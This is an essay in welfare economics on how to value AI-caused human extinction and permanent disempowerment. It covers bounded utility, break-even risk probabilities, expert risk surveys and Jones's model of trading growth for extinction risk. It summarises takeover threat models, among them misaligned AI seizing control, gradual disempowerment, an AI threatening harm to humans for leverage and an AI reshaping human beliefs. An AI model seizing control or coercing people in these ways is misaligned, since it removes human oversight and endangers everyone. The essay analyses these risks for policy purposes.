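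In another respect, extinction is easier to analyse than climate damage. The unknown spread in Weitzman's theorem can be arbitrarily large, but an unknown probability of extinction, q, cannot exceed 1, and expected utility depends only on its average. Someone who thinks that a 0.1 per cent risk and a 10 per cent risk are equally likely should act as if the risk were 5.05 per cent. Whatever q is, the expected loss cannot be greater than B. Uncertainty can make it infinite only by making B infinite, for example if there is no limit to how long humanity might otherwise last.

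### Extinction by deprivation

The case for keeping the original theorem is that people may die because they lose what they consume. Growiec and Prettner describe an AI system that takes over the economy and uses all energy and materials for a goal unrelated to human needs. The system is not hostile to people, but they die because nothing is left to keep them alive. In a variant taken from the computer scientists Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, the system tries to provide what people want, but its objective omits something essential, such as fresh water, oxygen or a survivable temperature. The system cuts the omitted item to the minimum because supplying it uses resources without advancing the objective.

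In both scenarios consumption falls toward zero while people are still alive, so the steep part of the CRRA curve applies. How much this adds to the loss depends on how long the decline lasts. For an American with 40 years left to live and the utility function 5.5 − 1/c, immediate death is a loss equal to 180 years' consumption. A month on 1 per cent of normal consumption before death raises the loss by about 4 per cent, but ten years at that level raise it to about 1,100 years' consumption, six times the loss from immediate death. Without water or oxygen the decline would take days at most. A slow loss of farmland or income to machines could take decades.

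But the ten-year figure is hard to believe, because some of the world's poorest people already live on about that much without regarding death as far preferable. A lower bound on utility corrects this, as Nordhaus intended. If no year of life can be worse than being dead, ten years of deprivation followed by death are no worse than immediate death. The bound then solves the problem of the steep curve, leaving only the loss from the deaths.

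Humanity need not become poor before it goes extinct. Growiec and Prettner also consider a system that produces something people value but that turns out to be lethal, such as a drug or an engineered microbe. In their calculations, consumption may grow by 30 per cent a year until the day humanity dies out. An economist who looked for the danger in the distribution of consumption would therefore miss it.

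The theorem's price for future consumption is also a poor guide if an AI system takes everything, because that could include stored food and fuel. In Horowitz and Lange's terms, the investment would return least when people needed it most. The price is more relevant to another of Growiec and Prettner's scenarios, in which people come to depend on an AI system that then stops working. When machines that nobody understands fail, the survivors have to rebuild with their own labour, perhaps from a primitive level of technology. They would be desperately poor, but they would be alive and able to use whatever earlier generations had stored.

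## How bad permanent disempowerment would be

Humans could survive the arrival of advanced AI but permanently lose control over their future. Neither reply to the dismal theorem was designed for this outcome, called permanent disempowerment. The value of a statistical life puts a price on deaths, and a bound on utility limits the harm from falling consumption, but disempowerment need not kill anyone and may raise consumption. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that AI systems take control and triple everyone's consumption, which otherwise stays at today's level. With η = 2, marginal utility after the takeover is a ninth of today's, so E[M], the price of future consumption, falls from β to about 0.82β. Judged only by its effect on consumption, the takeover would count as an improvement.

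*AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (Bales 2024) distinguishes several meanings of "disempowerment". Domination means that AI systems hold illegitimate power over people, whether or not they use it. A coach who directs a team with the players' consent does not dominate them. Incapacitation means that people can no longer build good lives for themselves, for example by finding food, shelter and friends. Disenfranchisement means that humanity has no influence over the decisions that shape civilization, not even through a human dictator. Permanent disempowerment is closest to lasting disenfranchisement, which people could suffer while living in comfort. Bales mostly leaves open how bad each condition would be.

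Other writers group disempowerment with extinction. Dung, in *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, gives extinction as an example of permanent disempowerment, and Growiec and Prettner use p(doom) to mean the probability of either. Grouping them is fine in an argument about whether AI will escape human control, but a cost-benefit analysis needs a separate value for each outcome.

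### Losing control gradually

People might lose power to AI systems suddenly or gradually. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, credits the idea of "gradual disempowerment" to Jan Kulveit and colleagues, who published it in 2025. They argue that economies and governments serve people partly because firms need workers and states need taxpayers and soldiers. As AI does more of this work, institutions have less reason to respond to what people want.

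Each step can be voluntary, because a firm that keeps slow human managers loses business to one that does not. The losses also reinforce each other. People without wages have less money to spend on influencing politics, and a government that no longer depends on their taxes has less reason to protect their incomes. None of this requires an AI system to be hostile or make a sudden leap in ability. Kulveit and colleagues consider the result an existential catastrophe because humanity could not recover its lost potential.

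### Survivors in Growiec and Prettner's model

AI takes over in the best scenario that Growiec and Prettner model as well as in the worst ones. They use "takeover" to mean that AI makes the most important decisions and people cannot interfere. The table shows how they value the scenarios in which people survive, at least for a time.

| Scenario | What happens to people | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| AI with humanity's goals takes over | They survive indefinitely | Full utility of fast-growing consumption |
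| AI's objective omits something vital or includes something lethal | They may survive until a new technology or product appears | Full utility until then, zero afterwards |
| Side effects of growth build up | They may lose agency, purpose and social ties | Full utility while alive, with a rising risk of extinction |
| AI stops working | They rebuild or die out | No figure |

None of these values is reduced to account for lost control. Growiec and Prettner mention suffering in "a dystopian world under TAI rule" (TAI is transformative AI) as a side effect of growth, but in their formula the sufferers still get the full utility of what they consume. No life in the model can be worse than death either, because consumption never falls below subsistence.

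Even a small deduction for the loss of human control could reverse their ranking of the best scenario. With growth of 30 per cent and a discount rate of 3 per cent, their figures imply that the good takeover is worth 83 per cent more than a future without a takeover if η is 1. If η is 1.5, it is worth only 0.3 per cent more, because utility is already close to its upper limit. A planner who deducted 0.5 per cent of welfare for that loss would then prefer to leave humans in charge.

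The value of temporary survival depends largely on the discount rate. If η is 1, growth is 30 per cent and everyone dies a century after the takeover, people keep 88 per cent of the value of the best scenario at a discount rate of 3 per cent, but only 36 per cent at 1 per cent. The difference matters because some writers expect disempowerment to end in extinction. According to the blog post *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, humans would be unlikely to survive gradual disempowerment for long. In *AI unemployment and AI extinction are often the same*, Grace (2026) expects mass unemployment and extinction to happen together in likely scenarios.

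### The share of welfare kept

Let s be the share of welfare that humanity keeps if it is permanently disempowered, on a scale where extinction is 0 and the future it would otherwise have had is 1. The loss from disempowerment is then (1 − s) times the loss from extinction. If s is 0.5, a 20 per cent risk of disempowerment is as bad as a 10 per cent risk of extinction.

| s | Loss, as a multiple of the loss from extinction | Extinction risk as bad as a 20% risk of disempowerment |
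|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 1% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 10% |
| 0 | 1 | 20% |
| −0.5 | 1.5 | 30% |
| −1 | 2 | 40% |

An s above 1 would make disempowerment an improvement, as it is in Growiec and Prettner's best scenario.

Someone who knows only that AI might take over must also allow for the chance that people die. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* estimates that a takeover by misaligned AI, which pursues goals its developers did not intend, has about a 25 per cent chance of killing everyone, and that about 35 per cent of people die if it does not. On average, about half of those now alive are killed. Counting only people now alive, a takeover is about half as bad as extinction if survivors lose nothing, and about three quarters as bad if they lose half their welfare.

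These numbers are guesses, which the post describes as low-effort, but the reasoning is clear. Keeping people alive would probably delay the AI systems' industrial expansion by less than a month and use less than a billionth of the resources they could eventually reach. Even slight concern for humans might therefore protect them from the expansion, though not from an AI that found mass killing useful for taking power. One reader of the post put the chance that AI would care even slightly at no more than 10 to 15 per cent. At those odds, a takeover would be nearly as bad as extinction.

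### A comfortable life without control

*Gradual Disempowerment Might Not Be So Bad* (2025) argues that losing control would make little difference to most people, because they have almost none now. The typical person cannot influence the economy, an election or the development of technology, yet is reasonably happy. It should not matter much to that person whether the distant officials and engineers are human. An economy run by AI could also end most compulsory work and greatly improve medicine. The essay compares humanity to the old aristocracy, whose descendants have lost political power but live better than their ancestors.

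*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* goes further, suggesting that handing decisions to AI could be a very good outcome if the AI is aligned (has the goals people want it to have), because humans are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent. On this view, s could be above 1.

The argument about the typical person describes daily life convincingly. But although a single voter lacks influence, voters together can remove a government that treats them badly, and most of them benefit from that whether or not their own vote mattered. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, people without individual power live well today partly because institutions still depend on them as a group. Their present happiness is then weak evidence about how they would live once institutions no longer did.

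The essay's optimistic case also depends on people continuing to receive a share of what the economy produces. It concedes that a single dominant AI would have no reason to leave them anything unless it was aligned, and that intense competition among many AI systems could slowly push them out of the economy. It offers the hope that the systems would respect property rights or keep humans alive out of charity, which would take few of their resources.

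### Self-government as a good in itself

Some philosophers think being in someone else's power is bad however well that power is used. Philip Pettit argues that a slave with a kind master is still unfree, because good treatment depends on the master's continuing goodwill. According to Bales, Robert Sparrow applies this idea to AI and argues that people should want to avoid domination by AI systems even if the systems never use their power.

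Anyone who holds this view can subtract an amount from welfare for lost self-government, whatever people's income. With the utility function 5.5 − 1/c, even unlimited consumption adds no more than 22 per cent to the value of a year of life today, so no amount of wealth can make up for the loss of self-government if it is worth more than that.

The size of the deduction depends on what people would otherwise have. Bales notes that a cruel dictator losing control differs from the loss of democratic control. AI systems might also set up institutions that limit their own power over humans, which might prevent domination even though humans no longer decided how civilization develops.

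### The future humans would have chosen

Other writers think most of the loss is in what humanity could have become. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, a forum post, predicts that disempowered humans will probably live well. A mature superintelligence would have no use for them, and so no motive to exploit them as people exploit farm animals. But humanity would get only a tiny part of the resources in the reachable universe, which the post puts at about 4 billion galaxies. That would permanently limit how far people could develop and how long their civilization could last.

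*Levels of Doom*, another forum post, separates extinction and disempowerment from "eutopia", a future in which people can become as capable as the most powerful AI systems if they want to. According to the post, people who feel powerless but content today tend not to see the difference between eutopia and disempowerment, and many of them consider neither one "doom".

How much humanity loses by getting a tiny share of the universe depends on whether the value of future lives has a ceiling. *Gradual Disempowerment Might Not Be So Bad* estimates that a billionth of the stars in the observable universe would amount to hundreds of galaxies. A billionth of the 4 billion reachable galaxies is only four, but four could still support far more people than have ever lived. If humanity could otherwise have had Bostrom's 10^52 digital lives, a billionth of them would be 10^43. If value is proportional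 to the number of lives, humanity keeps a billionth of the value (s = 10^-9), and disempowerment is almost exactly as bad as extinction. If the value of N lives is instead N/(N + K), with K at a trillion, s differs from 1 by about one part in 10^31, and humanity loses almost nothing.

Two people who agree on all the facts can therefore place the same outcome at opposite ends of the scale, even when the numbers involved are not enormous. In the expected thousand-year future at today's population, people now alive account for 4 per cent of the total value. If they lose nothing but later generations keep only a tenth of their welfare, s is 1 for someone who counts only the living and 0.14 for someone who counts everyone.

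These calculations give no value to the AI systems themselves. If their lives were good and counted equally, the loss would be smaller, though humans would still have no say in how most of the universe was used.

### Outcomes worse than extinction

One reader of *the other side of the tidal wave*, a post on the forum LessWrong, said that being useful, having political influence and competing with other people were essential to enjoying life. To this reader, a world in which AI gradually made every human skill a commodity seemed worse in many ways than sudden death. At least for this reader, s is negative even without poverty or pain.

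A deliberately cruel outcome would be worse, but *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* gives a reason to think it unlikely, since AI would gain nothing from human suffering. Redwood Research also considers active motives to harm people unlikely, but describes an exception in which an AI might threaten to hurt humans to influence someone else who cares about them. Carrying out the threat could leave people worse off than if they had died.

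Health economists already rate some states of health as worse than death. In *Modeling Valuations for EuroQol Health States* (1997), Paul Dolan analysed interviews with about 3,000 people in Britain. Interviewees compared ten years in a state of ill health with a shorter life in full health. If they thought the state was worse than death, they instead chose between dying at once and spending some time in that state followed by a period of full health. On a scale where full health is 1 and death is 0, being confined to bed with extreme pain and extreme anxiety or depression scored about −0.59.

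The researchers also had to choose a bound, because the interviews did not determine one. Someone who needed nine and three quarter years of full health to make up for three months in a state gave that state a raw score of −39. To prevent such answers from dominating the average, the researchers rescaled negative scores so that none could fall below −1. Extreme preferences cause the same problem in Millner's example of a society with a few extremely risk-averse members.

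A lower bound set at the utility of death is therefore too high for disempowerment. Suppose that people spend their remaining 40 years in a state with a score of −0.59. If those years would otherwise have been worth 180 years' consumption, the loss is about 286 years' consumption. With the bound at death, the calculated loss would be only 180. A policy that replaced a risk of extinction with an equal risk of this state would also appear to do no harm, although it would make things much worse.

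Treating death as the worst possible outcome is reasonable for a decline that soon ends in death, but not for a state that AI systems could maintain indefinitely. A limit on how bad any one year can be does not limit the total loss from such a state, because the state might outlast a normal lifetime and include people not yet born. If it were expected to last a thousand years, a score of −0.59 would raise the loss from 4,500 to about 7,200 years of consumption for each person now alive.

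### What evidence could set s

Several experiments have measured how much people will pay for control. David Owens, Zachary Grossman and Ryan Fackler, in *The Control Premium* (2014), let participants bet on either themselves or a partner to answer a quiz question correctly. Given what participants believed about their chances, betting on themselves would have maximised their expected earnings in 56 per cent of decisions, but they bet on themselves in 65 per cent. On average they were willing to give up between 8 and 15 per cent of their expected earnings to stay in control.

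Björn Bartling, Ernst Fehr and Holger Herz found a similar figure in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (2014). Participants first stated the terms on which they would let someone else make a decision that affected their pay. Later they put a price on the resulting gambles when there was no decision to make. The gambles they had demanded for giving up control were worth about 17 per cent more, on average, than those they would have faced if they had kept it.

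If people would give up 15 per cent of their consumption every year to keep self-government, the utility function above implies an s of 0.96 at today's consumption. The value falls to 0.78 if they would give up half, and to zero if they would give up 82 per cent. Participants in the experiments gave up only one small decision for an afternoon and still made all their other decisions, so although the results seem to support the view that disempowerment is nearly as good as the present, they may not apply to a permanent loss of self-government.

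Studies of life satisfaction cover larger differences in political power. In *Happiness, Economy and Institutions* (2000), Bruno Frey and Alois Stutzer used interviews with more than 6,000 residents of Switzerland, where some cantons give voters much more direct power than others. Each point on a six-point index of direct democracy raised the share of people who were completely satisfied by about 2.8 percentage points. The effect was smaller among foreign residents, who live under the same policies but cannot vote, which suggests that people value having a say as well as the policies that result.

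David Dorn and colleagues returned to the question in 2008 with newer Swiss data and found no robust relationship once they allowed for cultural differences between cantons, such as language. Even if the original result is right, it compares more democracy with less in one of the most democratic countries in the world, so it gives little guidance on how people would feel with no self-government at all.

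Surveys can measure how much people value democracy and freedom. Alicia Adserà, Andreu Arenas and Carles Boix (2023) asked people in Brazil, France and the United States to choose between imaginary societies that differed in income, economic growth, inequality, health insurance and whether they were democracies. Respondents were strongly attached to democracy, even if it meant a lower personal income. In *Beyond Happiness and Satisfaction* (2014), Daniel Benjamin and colleagues had about 4,600 Americans choose between combinations of small changes in different aspects of their lives. Freedom was among the aspects they valued most, along with family, health and security. But because the changes were small, we can't infer from these choices how bad it would be to lose all freedom.

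The form of a survey question also limits what we can learn from the answers. Suppose someone would accept the loss of self-government only if their income tripled. With the same utility function, s at today's income is 0.85. If no income would be enough, s is 0.78 or lower, but we cannot tell from the answer how much lower. Someone who would find the loss bearable and someone who would rather die could both refuse every offer, just as no sum will persuade people to accept some risks of death.

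Dolan's method does not have this limitation. A person who is indifferent between ten years under AI rule and eight years of self-government has an s of 0.8, and the same questions can produce scores below zero. But respondents would have to imagine something no society has experienced. Conquered nations have sometimes regained their independence, and dictators die. People living under conquest or dictatorship can therefore hope for change, and studies of their lives cannot separate the loss of self-government from the loss of that hope.

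The scale of the loss is also hard to measure with surveys, because respondents can say what self-government is worth to them but not to people who do not yet exist. If most of its value lies in the distant future, even a perfect survey of everyone now alive would measure only a small part of it.

Asking people after they had been disempowered might not help either, because they might adapt and report that they were satisfied. Bales also points out that AI systems could exercise power by shaping what people believe and want. Redwood Research counts an extreme version of this, in which an AI rewires everyone's brain to approve of it, as death. By that standard, s might be zero even if everyone gave their rulers perfect scores.

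## Whether bounded utility favours less caution about AI or more

Nordhaus and Millner wanted a lower bound on utility, which limits how bad extinction can be. This makes a society less cautious, because some risks are then too small to be worth removing. An upper bound limits how good the future can be, which makes a society more cautious because no amount of wealth can then justify a large risk of extinction.

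Weitzman's utility function is bounded below and above when η = 2, with utility equal to zero at death, λ today and at most λ + 1. People therefore lose λ if they die and gain at most 1 by becoming rich, so a higher λ raises what they would pay to remove a risk of extinction and lowers the risk they would accept to become rich.

### Break-even probabilities

If nothing limits the loss from extinction, Nordhaus's $10 trillion asteroid project is worth its cost at any probability of impact. If the loss is finite, the project is worth its cost only above a break-even probability. At $10 million each, the lives of the about 8.2 billion people now alive are worth $82 quadrillion, so the project breaks even at a probability of about 1 in 8,000.

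The American value of a statistical life is too high for most of the world. If the value rises in proportion to income, the world average is roughly $1.6 million and the project's break-even probability is about 1 in 1,300. If it rises by only half a per cent for each extra per cent of income, the average is about $4 million and the break-even probability is 1 in 3,300. Counting an expected thousand years of future generations multiplies the loss by 25 and lowers the American break-even probability to about 1 in 200,000.

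These figures assume that the project removes the whole risk. A project that removes a tenth of it breaks even only at a probability ten times as high.

*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) cites an estimate by Andrew Snyder-Beattie and colleagues that natural causes have less than a 1 in 870,000 chance of ending humanity in any year, or less than 1 in 8,700 over a century. Spending $10 trillion to remove every natural threat for a century would therefore not quite pay for itself, even at the American value per life, if only eight billion lives counted.

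The table applies Weitzman's formula, w = qλ/(1 + qλ), with λ set to 180 years' consumption. Without a lower bound, every entry would be close to 100 per cent.

| Risk of extinction removed | Share of consumption, paid within one year | Share of consumption, paid over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 0.018% | 0.0018% |
| 0.1% | 15% | 1.8% |
| 1% | 64% | 15% |
| 10% | 95% | 64% |

The bound changes the result almost completely in the top row, where an American would pay about $10 in total, but has much less effect in the bottom row. Giving up 1 per cent of consumption for ten years is worthwhile if it removes a risk of at least 1 in 1,800. Lowering the bound can therefore justify ignoring the risk from AI only if that risk is far below 1 per cent, or if spending can reduce it very little.

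### How likely an AI catastrophe is

Jones cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, in which the median answers were 5 or 10 per cent. But the questions covered "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and because those two outcomes can differ greatly in value, the answers are not estimates of q. Even if only a tenth of the 5 per cent is extinction and disempowered people would lose nothing, removing the 0.5 per cent risk of extinction would be worth 8 per cent of consumption for ten years.

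The researchers also disagreed widely. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) reports that the middle 90 per cent of answers to the most general question ran from 0 to 70 per cent, and that the mean was 16.2 per cent, about three times the median. Expected utility depends on the average probability, so a policymaker who trusted every respondent equally should act on the mean. If all of that probability were of extinction, acting on the mean would raise the ten-year payment from 47 to 74 per cent of consumption.

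In a 2022 tournament that Ezra Karger and colleagues organized, "superforecasters", who had a good record on other subjects, put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 0.38 per cent, while specialists put it at 3 per cent. By the same formula, removing the risk is worth 6 per cent of consumption for ten years on the superforecasters' estimate and 35 per cent on the specialists'. Both are large, so even with the lower bound, the superforecasters' estimate does not justify doing nothing.

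The format of the question may matter more than who answers it. Karger and colleagues also asked college graduates about the risk, and their estimates were almost a million times lower when the question included examples of very unlikely events with their odds. Dividing 5 per cent by a million gives 1 in 20 million, well below every break-even probability above. AI researchers are more used to numbers than the general public, but nobody knows how much the same change would lower their answers.

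The answers also depend on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey that put nearly the same question to the audience of an event at Harvard University. The median answer beforehand was between 40 and 60 per cent, probably in large part because worried people are more likely to attend. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objects to how Grace's survey framed its questions, and describes critics who think speculation about extinction distracts from present harms such as discrimination and loss of privacy.

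Newer surveys of experts measure attitudes more than probabilities. Severin Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts and found two opposed outlooks, one treating AI as a controllable tool and the other as an agent that people may be unable to control. Although 43 per cent agreed that catastrophic risks are generally overstated, 77 per cent thought technical researchers should be concerned about them. The least worried experts knew the least about safety research, perhaps because they had missed the main arguments, or because people read about a danger once they are worried about it. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping work on the most advanced systems.

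Kauk asked 241 language models Grace's question, and their median answer was 10 per cent. The models' answers varied much less than the researchers' did, but this is weak evidence that 10 per cent is right, because the models were probably repeating what people had written. Nearly a fifth of their explanations mentioned experts, surveys or forecasts.

Some individuals give far more extreme figures. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates from below 0.01 per cent, by the AI researcher Yann LeCun, to 99.9 per cent, by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. On LeCun's view the risk is below 1 in 10,000, so the $10 trillion project would fail even at the American price if only living people counted. If an expected thousand years of future generations counted too, the project would pass at any risk above 1 in 200,000, and a risk within LeCun's range could be above or below that threshold.

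In November 2026 Paul Christiano, who had just joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, warned of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" (Shivaune Field, *'Sock puppets'*, Forbes Australia, 2026). He later said the risk over the next year was closer to 10 per cent than to 1 per cent, and stressed that this was a private opinion (Constantin, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, 2026).

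Christiano uses "takeover" to mean that AI systems make the decisions that matter on Earth and people cannot stop them. The definition does not require any deaths, but Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless* that Christiano thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die. If a takeover would kill about half of humanity on average, as Redwood Research guesses, a 10 per cent risk of takeover gives each person a 5 per cent risk of death. Slashdot's *Anthropic Researcher Believes More Than 10% Chance AI 'Could Kill All Humans'* (2026) relays a BBC report that Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, puts the chance of human extinction by AI within the next decade above 10 per cent.

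None of these numbers is based on a record of past events, and the people who give them often share the same arguments. But a sceptic has to be very confident for the lower bound to justify inaction. Suppose a policymaker thinks the risk is either 5 per cent or zero, and values lives at the world average of $1.6 million. A $10 trillion project that removed the risk would be worth its cost unless the policymaker was more than 98 per cent sure that the risk was zero. The conclusion is less secure if the project might not work. If the risk is 5 per cent, the project has to remove at least 1/66 of it to be worth its cost, and no survey measures whether any project could.

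### Risking extinction for growth

So far the question has been how much to pay for safety. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023; revised version published 2024), Jones asks how much extinction risk a society should accept for the growth that AI could bring.

In the simplest version, AI raises consumption by a rate g in each year of use and has a probability δ of killing everyone. Society uses it for T years and then stops. To keep the mathematics simple, Jones assumes that all the growth and all the danger arrive at once, and that survivors enjoy the new level of consumption for ever. Society chooses T to maximize

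e^(−δT) × U(e^(gT)),

where the first factor is the probability of survival. One more year of AI costs δ times the value of life and gains g times consumption. Society should therefore stop when

v(c) = g/δ,

where v(c) is the value of a year of life in years of consumption. Jones sets v at 6 for the average American today, based on $250,000 for a year of life and $40,000 for a year's consumption. This is somewhat higher than the 4.5 implied by his later work on safety budgets.

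If AI brings growth of 10 per cent a year and a 1 per cent annual risk of extinction, society should use it until a year of life is worth ten years' consumption. How long that takes depends on η.

| η | Years of AI use | Increase in consumption | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (logarithmic utility) | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 57% | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 27% | 2% |

With logarithmic utility, v rises only with the logarithm of consumption, so people have to become 55 times richer before v reaches 10 and life is too valuable to risk. With η = 2, v rises in proportion to consumption and reaches 10 much sooner. If the annual risk is 2 per cent instead of 1, society should not use the AI at all for any of the three values of η, because a year of life is already worth more than five years' consumption.

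These results leave out growth that would happen without AI. *'The AI Dilemma'*, an Effective Altruism Forum post that extends Jones's model, adds ordinary growth of 2 per cent a year and lets the risk arrive gradually. In one of its cases, with nearly logarithmic utility, the best period of AI use falls from 37 years to 15. In another, ordinary growth is enough to make the society reject AI altogether.

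### The limit of one in seven

Jones's richer model replaces the yearly risk with a single one. Society decides once whether to adopt AI. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 per cent a year and 1 per cent of people die each year. If society adopts AI, everyone dies immediately with probability q. If people survive, consumption grows by 10 per cent a year in one case and becomes infinite at once in the other, which Jones calls a singularity. The table gives the highest q at which adopting AI is worthwhile.

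| η | 10% growth | 10% growth, death rate halved | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% | 27% |

For η = 2, the result for infinite consumption is easy to derive. If a year of life is worth six years' consumption and today's consumption is 1, utility is

U(c) = 7 − 1/c.

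Life today has a utility of 6, and no level of consumption can raise it above 7. If everyone dies with probability q and otherwise has unlimited consumption for ever, expected utility is 7(1 − q). This is at least 6 only if

q ≤ 1/7.

No permanent gain in consumption can therefore compensate for a risk above 1 in 7, or about 14 per cent. If a year of life is worth only 4.5 years' consumption, the limit is 1 in 5.5, or 18 per cent.

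Ordinary growth lowers the limit further, because people would become richer without taking the risk. At Jones's growth and discount rates, growth raises the average utility of a future without AI from 6 to 6.5. The limit is then 1 − 6.5/7, or 1 in 14 (the 7.1 per cent in the table).

The number of people does not affect the 1 in 7 limit. If future generations count, extinction destroys more lives, but unlimited consumption also benefits more people, and the two effects cancel. Once ordinary growth is included, giving more weight to the future lowers the limit, because later generations would be rich anyway. When Jones cuts the discount rate by about 1.5 percentage points, the limit for η = 2 falls from 7.1 to 3.1 per cent.

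Jones attributes the caution at η = 2 and 3 to bounded utility, but the top row of the table shows that a bound is not enough. Utility also has an upper bound when η is 1.01, and yet society should accept a 93 per cent risk of extinction for infinite consumption. What matters is how close people already are to the bound. With η = 2 they have six sevenths of the highest possible utility, and with η = 1.01 they have about 6 per cent of it. For any η above 1, the limit before ordinary growth is

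1/(1 + 6(η − 1)),

which is 25 per cent for η = 1.5 and about 8 per cent for η = 3.

The evidence for a tight upper bound is no better than the evidence for Weitzman's floor. Economists estimate η from people with ordinary incomes, and the result for infinite consumption depends on extending the curve far beyond any income they have observed. If Lashkari is right that the effect of income on the price of life fits an η of 0.3 to 0.8, and the same η applies to these choices, utility has no upper bound. A society could then accept any risk short of certain extinction for a large enough gain.

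Current estimates of risk fall on both sides of these limits. With η = 2, the survey median of 5 per cent almost equals the 4.9 per cent that Jones's society would accept for growth of 10 per cent, while the mean of 16.2 per cent exceeds even the 1 in 7 limit. The superforecasters' 0.38 per cent is low enough to justify adopting AI in every case in the table. Two planners with the same bounded utility function could reach opposite decisions about AI because they trust different forecasters.

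### Longer lives and more people

AI that lengthens lives is the exception in Jones's results. Halving the death rate in the model raises life expectancy from 100 to 200 years and the acceptable risk for η = 2 from 4.9 to 29 per cent. A bound on utility limits the value of a year of life but not the number of years, and Jones says longer lives and extinction are "in the same units".

Most of the effect comes from lower mortality, not consumption. Jones discounts the future by 1 per cent a year, and the death rate adds another 1 per cent. Halving the death rate lowers the total from 2 to 1.5 per cent. This makes the future a third more valuable, which is enough on its own to justify a 25 per cent risk of extinction.

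Here, giving more weight to the future makes society less cautious. At the lower discount rate, society would accept a 91 per cent risk of extinction in exchange for infinite consumption and a halved death rate. The future with AI is worth about eleven times the future without it, mainly because the birth rate stays the same while fewer people die, so the population grows faster for ever. Jones gives a simpler example without permanent population growth. If a fixed number of people are born each year, doubling their lifespans doubles the population, and a total utilitarian would accept a 50 per cent risk of extinction for that.

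These figures assume that the only alternative to building this AI now is never having longer lives. Jones recognizes that it may be better to wait until the risk falls. If a slower, safer route would also halve the death rate, the risky route's only advantage is that the improvement comes some years sooner. Someone who gives no weight to people who would not otherwise exist should also leave the extra population out of the calculation, although people now alive would still gain from longer lives.

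*Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model*, a blog post, asks why AI that abolished scarcity would change the death rate but not the birth rate. If AI raises population growth from 1 to 2 per cent a year, the post calculates an acceptable risk of extinction of 52 per cent, compared with 30 per cent in Jones's original model. The acceptable risk falls to 36 per cent if value rises only with the logarithm of population, and to 8 per cent if the value of population has an upper bound. The 8 per cent figure hardly depends on how fast the population grows, because with billions of people alive value is already close to the bound.

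A ceiling on the total value of lives thus restores most of the caution that a ceiling on the value of each life does not provide. According to the post, society may also face more than one such decision. If it accepted a 30 per cent risk three times, its chance of surviving all three would be only 34 per cent.

### Pausing to make AI safer

*‘The AI Dilemma’* finds that a cautious society is not the keenest to pause AI for safety research. It considers a six-month pause that lowers the annual risk of extinction from 1 per cent to 0.95 or 0.9 per cent, for an AI that brings growth of 30 per cent a year. The pause is worthwhile only if η is low and either the discount rate is low or the pause achieves the larger reduction. In the best case, the pause makes the future 3.3 per cent more valuable, and the losses in other cases are around 0.4 per cent.

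This is because a society with a higher η uses the dangerous AI only briefly. In Jones's simple model, with the same growth and risk, it uses the AI for about 80 years if utility is logarithmic but only five years if η is 2. Cutting the annual risk by a tenth then raises the chance of survival by nearly four percentage points in the logarithmic case and by half a point when η is 2. The more cautious society therefore gains less from the pause, which still delays its growth by six months.

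This is a weak argument against pausing in practice. It works only if a society can switch AI off after five years and keep everything it has gained, and a pause might lower the risk by much more than a tenth. In August 2025 the post's author also found an error in the code used to calculate the ideal length of a pause, and reported that a pause is justified in some cases where the original had recommended none.

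### Safety in a richer society

Curved utility makes a society more cautious as it grows richer. With U = 7 − 1/c, someone who consumes twice the American average has a utility of 6.5, so the highest risk of extinction they should accept for unlimited consumption is 1 in 14. Someone who consumes half the average has a utility of 5 and should accept up to 2 in 7. People in poor countries might therefore reasonably favour a gamble that people in rich countries reject, although both would die if it failed.

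Trammell and Aschenbrenner build a model of economic growth on this effect. Technology A grows at a steady rate. Each year society consumes a share x of what it could produce, so consumption is c = Ax, and gives up the rest for safety. The annual risk of catastrophe is proportional to

A^α × x^β,

where β is greater than both α and 1. More advanced technology is more dangerous at any given x, but because β exceeds α, a society that kept its consumption fixed and devoted all its growth to safety could reduce the risk.

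Once society spends anything on safety, the best policy makes the benefit of 1 per cent more consumption equal to the harm from the extra risk. The benefit is proportional to c^(1−η), and the harm is proportional to the annual risk multiplied by the value of civilization. If η is above 1, the value of civilization levels off as people grow rich while the benefit of 1 per cent more consumption keeps shrinking, so the annual risk has to shrink too. With η = 2, the annual risk eventually halves whenever consumption doubles.

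Humanity has a chance of surviving indefinitely only if η is above 1, because only then does the risk fall fast enough. With logarithmic utility, the annual risk under the best policy falls in proportion to 1/t after t years. These risks add up without limit, so a catastrophe is certain eventually. If η is below 1, the annual risk never falls below some positive level. The upper bound on utility that makes Jones's society refuse large gambles therefore also makes this society spend enough to have a chance of surviving indefinitely.

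The risk may not fall until late, because poor societies in the model spend nothing on safety. It first rises with technology and later declines, a pattern Trammell and Aschenbrenner call an existential risk Kuznets curve, after a similar curve for pollution. In their illustration, η is 1.5, technology grows by 2 per cent a year and today's annual risk is 0.1 per cent. The risk rises for about another 25 years and eventually declines by only about 0.4 per cent a year. In this illustration, humanity has roughly a 65 per cent chance of never suffering a catastrophe of its own making.

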